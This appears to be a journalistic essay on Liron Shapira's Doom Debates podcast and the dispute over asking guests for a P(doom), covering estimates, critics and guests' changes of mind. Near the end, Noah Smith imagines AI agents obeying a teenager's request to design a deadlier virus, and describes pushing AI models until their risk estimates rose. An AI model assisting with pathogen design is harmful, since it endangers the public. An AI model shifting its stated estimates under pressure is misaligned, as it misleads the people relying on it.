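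The year before, Shapira had called his show a "sanctuary" where he or a moderator he trusted would ensure a high-quality debate. He said that people who made their case there should get an award for engaging at a high standard. The May debate, which Shapira moderated himself, fell well short of this. It was not quite the only lapse, since he had acknowledged on the earlier livestream that people were calling some of his recent debates about violence low quality. But 47F was an extreme case, and one bad hour is weak evidence about the many episodes in which a guest came to talk.

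### Whether guests change their minds

Shapira has said that persuading guests isn't the goal, but in February 2026 he told the video makers that he asks guests why their P(doom) isn't above 50% and tries to change their minds. He rarely succeeds. Hanson's estimate was still below 1% after their debate, though Shapira thought he and Hanson had identified some of the reasons they disagree.

Liam Robins, whose estimate rose in 2025, is the clearest exception, and Noah Smith may be another. According to Doom Debates' episode list, Smith returned to the show in March 2026 to explain why his P(doom) had risen tenfold. The episode's title doesn't mention his earlier appearance as a reason, and he could have changed his mind because of something he read or because AI had improved. His P(doom) could also still be low if it was very low before.

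Shapira blames the guests' habits. He wants them to use double crux, in which each person names the belief that would change their conclusion if it turned out to be false. Most guests, he says, argue like pundits, making points and defending their egos without ever showing what would change their minds. Eneasz was more forgiving. He went from believing in God to atheism over several months, not through any single conversation. If most people change that way, asking for a new number at the end of an episode will miss much of the effect. Asking again a year later would help, but the show would need a record of the earlier answer. When Elmore came back, she couldn't remember what she had said the previous time.

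The audience may be no easier to persuade than the guests. Asked whether guests get angry with him, Shapira said that they usually leave happy, and that a guest's followers think the guest won while his own followers think he did. He presented this as good news because it makes guests willing to return, but it also means that people on both sides hear the same two hours as support for what they already thought.

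The hosts of The Bayesian Conspiracy had seen the same thing in the old debates about religion, but they believed those debates had helped make atheism respectable over time. Shapira hopes for a similar effect. That is possible, but many other things changed over those years, and nobody in the conversation offered a way to separate the debates' influence from those changes.

The choice of guests makes the debates harder to interpret. Most of Shapira's invitations are unsuccessful, though he says the success rate is rising, and people who agree to argue publicly about AI doom are unlikely to be typical of those who dismiss it. They may be unusually open-minded or unusually confident. Other guests already take the risk seriously. In April 2026 these included Emad Mostaque, the former head of Stability AI, who put his P(doom) at 50%, and the science YouTuber Justin Helps, who put his at 70%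 by 2100.

Serhat proposes that both sides finish by saying what evidence would change their minds. This would at least separate guests who are waiting for evidence from those who can't think of any. Shapira has already said that his hypothesis starts to break if AIs can run large projects, even whole countries' projects, better than the best humans can and there is still no sign of doom. Slow progress towards that point would change only his timeline. That evidence would arrive only after someone had built the systems he wants to stop, so he and a sceptical guest couldn't use it to settle their disagreement beforehand.

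## The dispute over P(doom) as the show's central question

Shapira asks guests "What's your P(doom)?" in a recurring segment that opens with robots singing the question. Some people who dislike the question worry about AI as much as he does. Most of them object to the term in general rather than to Doom Debates. One guest did complain about it to Shapira on air, but likes the show overall.

Shapira's own P(doom) has hardly changed. On Theo Jaffee's podcast in December 2023, he gave his usual 50% by 2040 and said he might go to 60% or 70% by 2060. He wouldn't forecast much further, because if AI hasn't run out of control by then, some of his assumptions are probably wrong. In February 2026 he still said about 50%, but over roughly the next twenty years, which moves the date from 2040 to around 2046.

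Shapira's reasons for his 50% estimate may have changed more than the estimate itself. In the 2025 crossover episode, he called "foom", a sudden jump in which an AI improves itself far beyond human ability, perhaps within days, the most likely way for doom to happen. A year later, in *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, he put the chance of foom at only 10%. If he meant the same thing by "foom" both times, most of his 50% now comes from slower routes, a change that a listener who heard only "50%" each time would have missed.

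### What the Doom Train adds

The Doom Train is Shapira's main way of finding out why a guest gives a particular P(doom), since two guests can both say 1% for unrelated reasons. Robin Hanson thinks a century could easily pass without superintelligence. Shapira cites the AI researcher Yann LeCun as someone who gets off the train near the end because he expects engineers to solve the control problem as they go. Faster progress in AI ought to worry Hanson, but not necessarily someone with LeCun's view.

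Shapira nearly named the show after the Train. He says he wanted to catalogue everyone's "doom DNA", the set of steps each person accepts or rejects. At Manifest 2025, a forecasting conference, he took the audience through stops such as "AI Won't Be a Physical Threat" and "AI Capabilities Will Rise at a Manageable Pace". Another episode from that June, *Poking holes in the AI doom argument*, has 83 stops.

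The list's length makes it hard to convert into a probability. If doom required all 83 claims to be true, and the claims were independent, someone who was 95% sure of each would have a P(doom) of about 1.4%, while someone who was 99% sure of each would have a P(doom) of 43%. People who worry about AI call this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. Splitting an argument into many steps can lower the total probability because people treat the steps as independent and forget that there may be other ways to reach the same outcome.

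Shapira avoids the calculation. He calls the Train a lattice of arguments and says it isn't really linear. Many of the stops overlap, and a person who rejects foom might still expect humans to lose control gradually. The Train is therefore useful for finding where two people disagree, but it can't establish that 50% is the right total.

### Whether the number has any basis

Jaffee presented Shapira with the best-known version of this objection, which he attributed to the physicist David Deutsch. According to Jaffee, Deutsch's recipe for a P(doom) is to pick a number between zero and one, not too close to either end, and stop there.

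In November 2024, Shapira spent two episodes debating the objection with Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg, the hosts of the podcast Increments. Both draw on Deutsch and on Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that knowledge grows when people propose explanations and try to refute them. They think probabilities make sense when there is data to calculate them from, but that a percentage for a one-off event like AI doom is a guess that looks like a measurement. They would rather criticise the explanation for why doom is supposed to happen.

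Some of the answers people give Shapira fit this criticism. One video maker at his February 2026 talk said he had no P(doom) because he hadn't thought about it deeply enough, and Shapira replied, "you should get one today". Another said he lacked the technical expertise to make his own estimate, so he used 10% to 20%, which he remembered as the average from a survey of AI researchers. If many people borrow their numbers this way, agreement among them is weak evidence, since they may all be repeating the same few guesses.

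Shapira defends the question by arguing that people have to act, and that anyone deciding how much to spend on preventing a disaster relies on some idea of how likely it is, even if they refuse to state it. He compared his 10% to 90% range to the spread of results from many simulations, some in which countries cooperate to stop AI and others in which they race ahead. He also told critics that most people would think an estimate of 0.01% was obviously too low, so there must be a figure between 0.01% and 50% that sounds rough but fair.

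This is a good reply to anyone who says that no number can be better than another, but it gives little support to 50% in particular, because a sceptic might stop objecting at 2%.

Jaffee then asked whether Shapira's intuitions might simply overstate the risk of doom, given that the world has lived with nuclear weapons for about eighty years. Shapira answered that with a 1% risk each year, the chance of getting through eighty years is about 45%, so humanity may just have won a coin flip. His arithmetic is right, but Jaffee had suggested a range of 1% to 5%, and at 5% a year the chance of surviving that long is under 2%. A long period without a catastrophe can therefore be evidence against some estimates of its probability. Advanced AI doesn't have a comparable track record yet, so Shapira's number can't be checked this way.

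### Whether two answers are comparable

*Stop talking about p(doom)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, argues that people concerned about AI should drop the term. It says a speaker might mean that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, that it does so within 80 to 200 years, or that everyone dies shortly after someone builds human-level AI or superintelligence. These could have very different probabilities. The post is about online arguments in general and doesn't discuss Shapira's show, but the same confusion occurs there.

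The video maker who publishes as FutureTense told Shapira that his P(doom) was about 80% if people end up building superintelligence, but probably lower overall because they could still stop. If doom can come only from superintelligence, the two figures are related like this:

P(doom) = P(someone builds superintelligence) × P(doom if someone builds it)

He didn't say how likely he thinks it is that anyone will build superintelligence. If he thought the chance was 50%, his conditional estimate of 80% would give an overall P(doom) of 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, which is lower than Shapira's 50%. Shapira has also given a conditional figure, of roughly 75%, so the two men nearly agree on how dangerous superintelligence would be. Shapira's two figures imply about a two-in-three chance that someone builds it, since 0.67 × 0.75 is about 0.5.

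People also differ in whether they allow for the possibility that their whole way of thinking is wrong. Jaffee quoted Yudkowsky's P(doom) as 99.5%. Shapira took this to be what Yudkowsky's theory implies, and thought Yudkowsky would agree to factor in a 1% or 2% chance that the theory is nonsense. That adjustment is far too small to explain the gap between Shapira's estimate and Yudkowsky's. Shapira says he accepts nearly all of Yudkowsky's argument but is less confident in his own understanding of it, so he allows for a much greater chance of surprises.

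Yudkowsky has publicly complained about the term P(doom). Shapira also recalled an old article in which Yudkowsky argued against using probabilities in some circumstances, and said he wasn't sure whether he agreed with it. Neither seems to have been a criticism of Doom Debates, on which Yudkowsky has been a guest.

The usual reply is to ask what the person means. *In partial defence of p(doom)*, whose author puts their own P(doom) at around 80%, treats the number as a quick way to decide what to talk about next. If an employee of a leading AI company says less than 1%, the author explains the basic arguments. If the employee says 80%, they can discuss what someone in that job should do. The author doesn't think the number is much use to two people who already know the arguments, and doesn't recommend spreading the term.

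Shapira's position is close to this. He told Jaffee that he didn't want to nitpick 10% versus 50%, and he has conceded that if nearly everyone were between 10% and 90%, debating the exact figure would be a waste of time. But more than a third of his guests either give a far lower figure or dispute the idea of giving one at all. His favourite example is the debate between Max Tegmark, who said over 90%, and Dean Ball, who said under 0.1%. Shapira thinks these answers explain most of their disagreement about policy.

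Opening with the question is a reasonable way to sort guests roughly, because no plausible difference in wording would change an answer from 0.1% to 90%. For guests in the middle, the host would learn more by asking for two numbers: the chance that someone builds superintelligence, and the chance of doom if they do. A commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)* suggested the same split.

### Mockery and the general public

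Shapira told the video makers that some people think the phrase cheapens the idea of doom, while others use it to make fun of doomers. He responded by making it the show's slogan. This may make the mockery less hurtful, and a sung question is certainly easier to remember than a carefully worded one, but it doesn't really answer people who object to a jingle about the end of humanity.

*Stop talking about p(doom)* makes the more practical argument that most people aren't used to explicit probabilities and already find the idea of AI killing everyone strange, so a speaker who combines the two gives them an easy reason to dismiss both. The post recommends plain statements such as "We're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology." It also says that a high P(doom) has become a way to signal group membership. One of the video makers gave Shapira a range of 10% to 30% and added that "shooting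 higher is better", apparently as a joke. But the post is self-described speculation based on arguments on Twitter, and it has no data on how ordinary listeners react.

One commenter disagreed, saying that people used to dismiss warnings about extinction because they seemed to rest on tiny probabilities multiplied by enormous stakes. The commenter thought that calling the danger likely made the warnings more persuasive. Another person agreed in a reply, but thought "bad things are likely" would reach an average person better than "bad things are 50% likely".

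Shapira seems to agree when he isn't on his own show. Asked how to explain the subject to someone's mother or cousin, he suggested an explanation with no percentage in it: human-level AI is coming soon, we aren't prepared for it, and "What do you think?"

Noah Smith attacked the approach when he returned to the show in March 2026. The episode, *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, opens with Smith telling Shapira that his and Yudkowsky's record of getting safety policies adopted was "pathetic". Smith said that officials in Washington ask him whether he is "with the Yudkowsky people" and that talking to them about P(doom) achieves nothing. He thinks policymakers act only on dangers that resemble something they have seen, so campaigners should start with the risk of terrorists using AI to make a virus.

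Smith objected mainly to the warning about superintelligence, and would presumably have objected just as much if Shapira had left out the percentages. Shapira admitted that he doesn't really talk to people in Washington, but said some there support the message of Yudkowsky's institute, a few of them only in private. He also said he couldn't hope for good policy while his guests' estimates were so low. Smith replied that Shapira would never raise them enough.

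### Fear and fatalism

Eneasz Brodski and Steven Zuber, who host The Bayesian Conspiracy, broadly share Shapira's worries but doubted that everyone should. Brodski had seen people fall into serious depression after accepting the arguments. Shapira asked whether he would snap his fingers if doing so would give 95% of the world's population a P(doom) of 95%. "Honestly, I might not," Brodski said, unless there were some way for people to go on raising children and having barbecues. He also feared that others would see the damage and avoid learning about the subject.

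Shapira, who cheerfully calls his work fearmongering, said that Brodski was exaggerating the recoil, since a bullet usually does more damage than the gun's kick. He also compared fear to a fever, which is unpleasant but helps the body fight an infection. Zuber pointed out that a gun needs a target, and most people who learn about AI risk don't have an obvious one. This criticism is fair, because Shapira isn't sure which action to recommend.

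Shapira also argued that the worst reactions come from an unusual group, because many of the first people to seek out a message of doom were already drawn to despair. He suggested that a mainstream audience might cope better. Brodski accepted that this was possible and mentioned the decades when people lived with the fear of nuclear war, but neither had figures. Shapira's own calm is poor evidence of how others would cope, since he says he has always had a high "happiness set point" and spends almost no time feeling sad about doom.

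A commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)* thought the number encourages fatalism, because people quote it as though nothing they do could change it. Shapira's estimates don't support that reading, since most of his 50% chance of survival comes from people pausing AI or otherwise not building superintelligence. But viewers would also have to hear his 75% figure to realise how much he thinks depends on that choice, and the slogan is only about the overall number.

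### When the number moves

A guest's answer is also a record that someone can check later. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, evidently by Liam Robins, reports that his estimate, which started at 3.38%, rose further in the year after his debate with Shapira. Few people could defend an estimate to two decimal places, but having the earlier number makes it easier to tell how far he moved.

Smith's change is larger and harder to interpret. In December 2025 he told Shapira that his P(doom) was 0.1%, meaning human extinction. When he returned three months later he said about 10%, but this included a collapse of civilisation that left survivors. He thought he would previously have given "maybe" 1% for collapse, which makes the increase about tenfold. His two headline answers differ by a factor of a hundred, but they refer to different events.

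Shapira suggested that perhaps half of the 10% was permanent doom, which is what he means by "doom". Smith wouldn't give a figure because he had no good idea whether survivors could rebuild.

Smith still disagreed with Shapira about superintelligence and thought a godlike AI would have little reason to kill anyone. He now worried about an earlier stage of AI, which he compared to a genie because it would be powerful enough to do enormous harm and obedient enough to do it for whoever asked. In his main scenario, an angry teenager tells a set of AI agents to design a much deadlier version of COVID with a long incubation period and order it from a laboratory. He found it reassuring when AI agents disobeyed, since a disobedient agent might refuse the teenager and would warn everyone else that something was wrong.

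He said he had changed his mind because AI agents could now work for a long time without straying from a person's instructions. He said Yudkowsky's influence had kept him thinking about the wrong danger, and he didn't mention being persuaded by his first debate with Shapira.

Masrani and Chugg could cite Smith's account of how he reached 10% in support of their position. He asked several AI models for an estimate, and their answers started at 1.5%. He then "badgered" them with further considerations until the estimates reached 10%, after which they rose little. He also looked at a 2023 study of forecasters, whose answers clustered around zero and 10%, and decided that people should act as if the 10% group were right.

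Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, points out that a consistent person should never think it more than 10% likely that their probability for something will later rise tenfold. Someone at 1% should therefore be at least 90% confident of never reaching 10%. The rise in Smith's estimate doesn't prove that his old one was careless, because an unlikely change can still happen. It would be stronger evidence of carelessness if many of Shapira's guests with low estimates had raised them similarly, but Shapira says hardly any have.

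The two men spent about ten minutes trying to work out what had changed. Shapira asked what Smith would have said a year earlier, and Smith answered "probably about ten percent", apparently meaning that he would have said so if he had known what he knew now. Shapira said he had thought they were announcing a big update. Near the end, he asked whether Smith would have said a couple of years earlier that people needed to be more scared. Smith said he had thought then that people were about as scared as they should be, but now thought they weren't scared enough.
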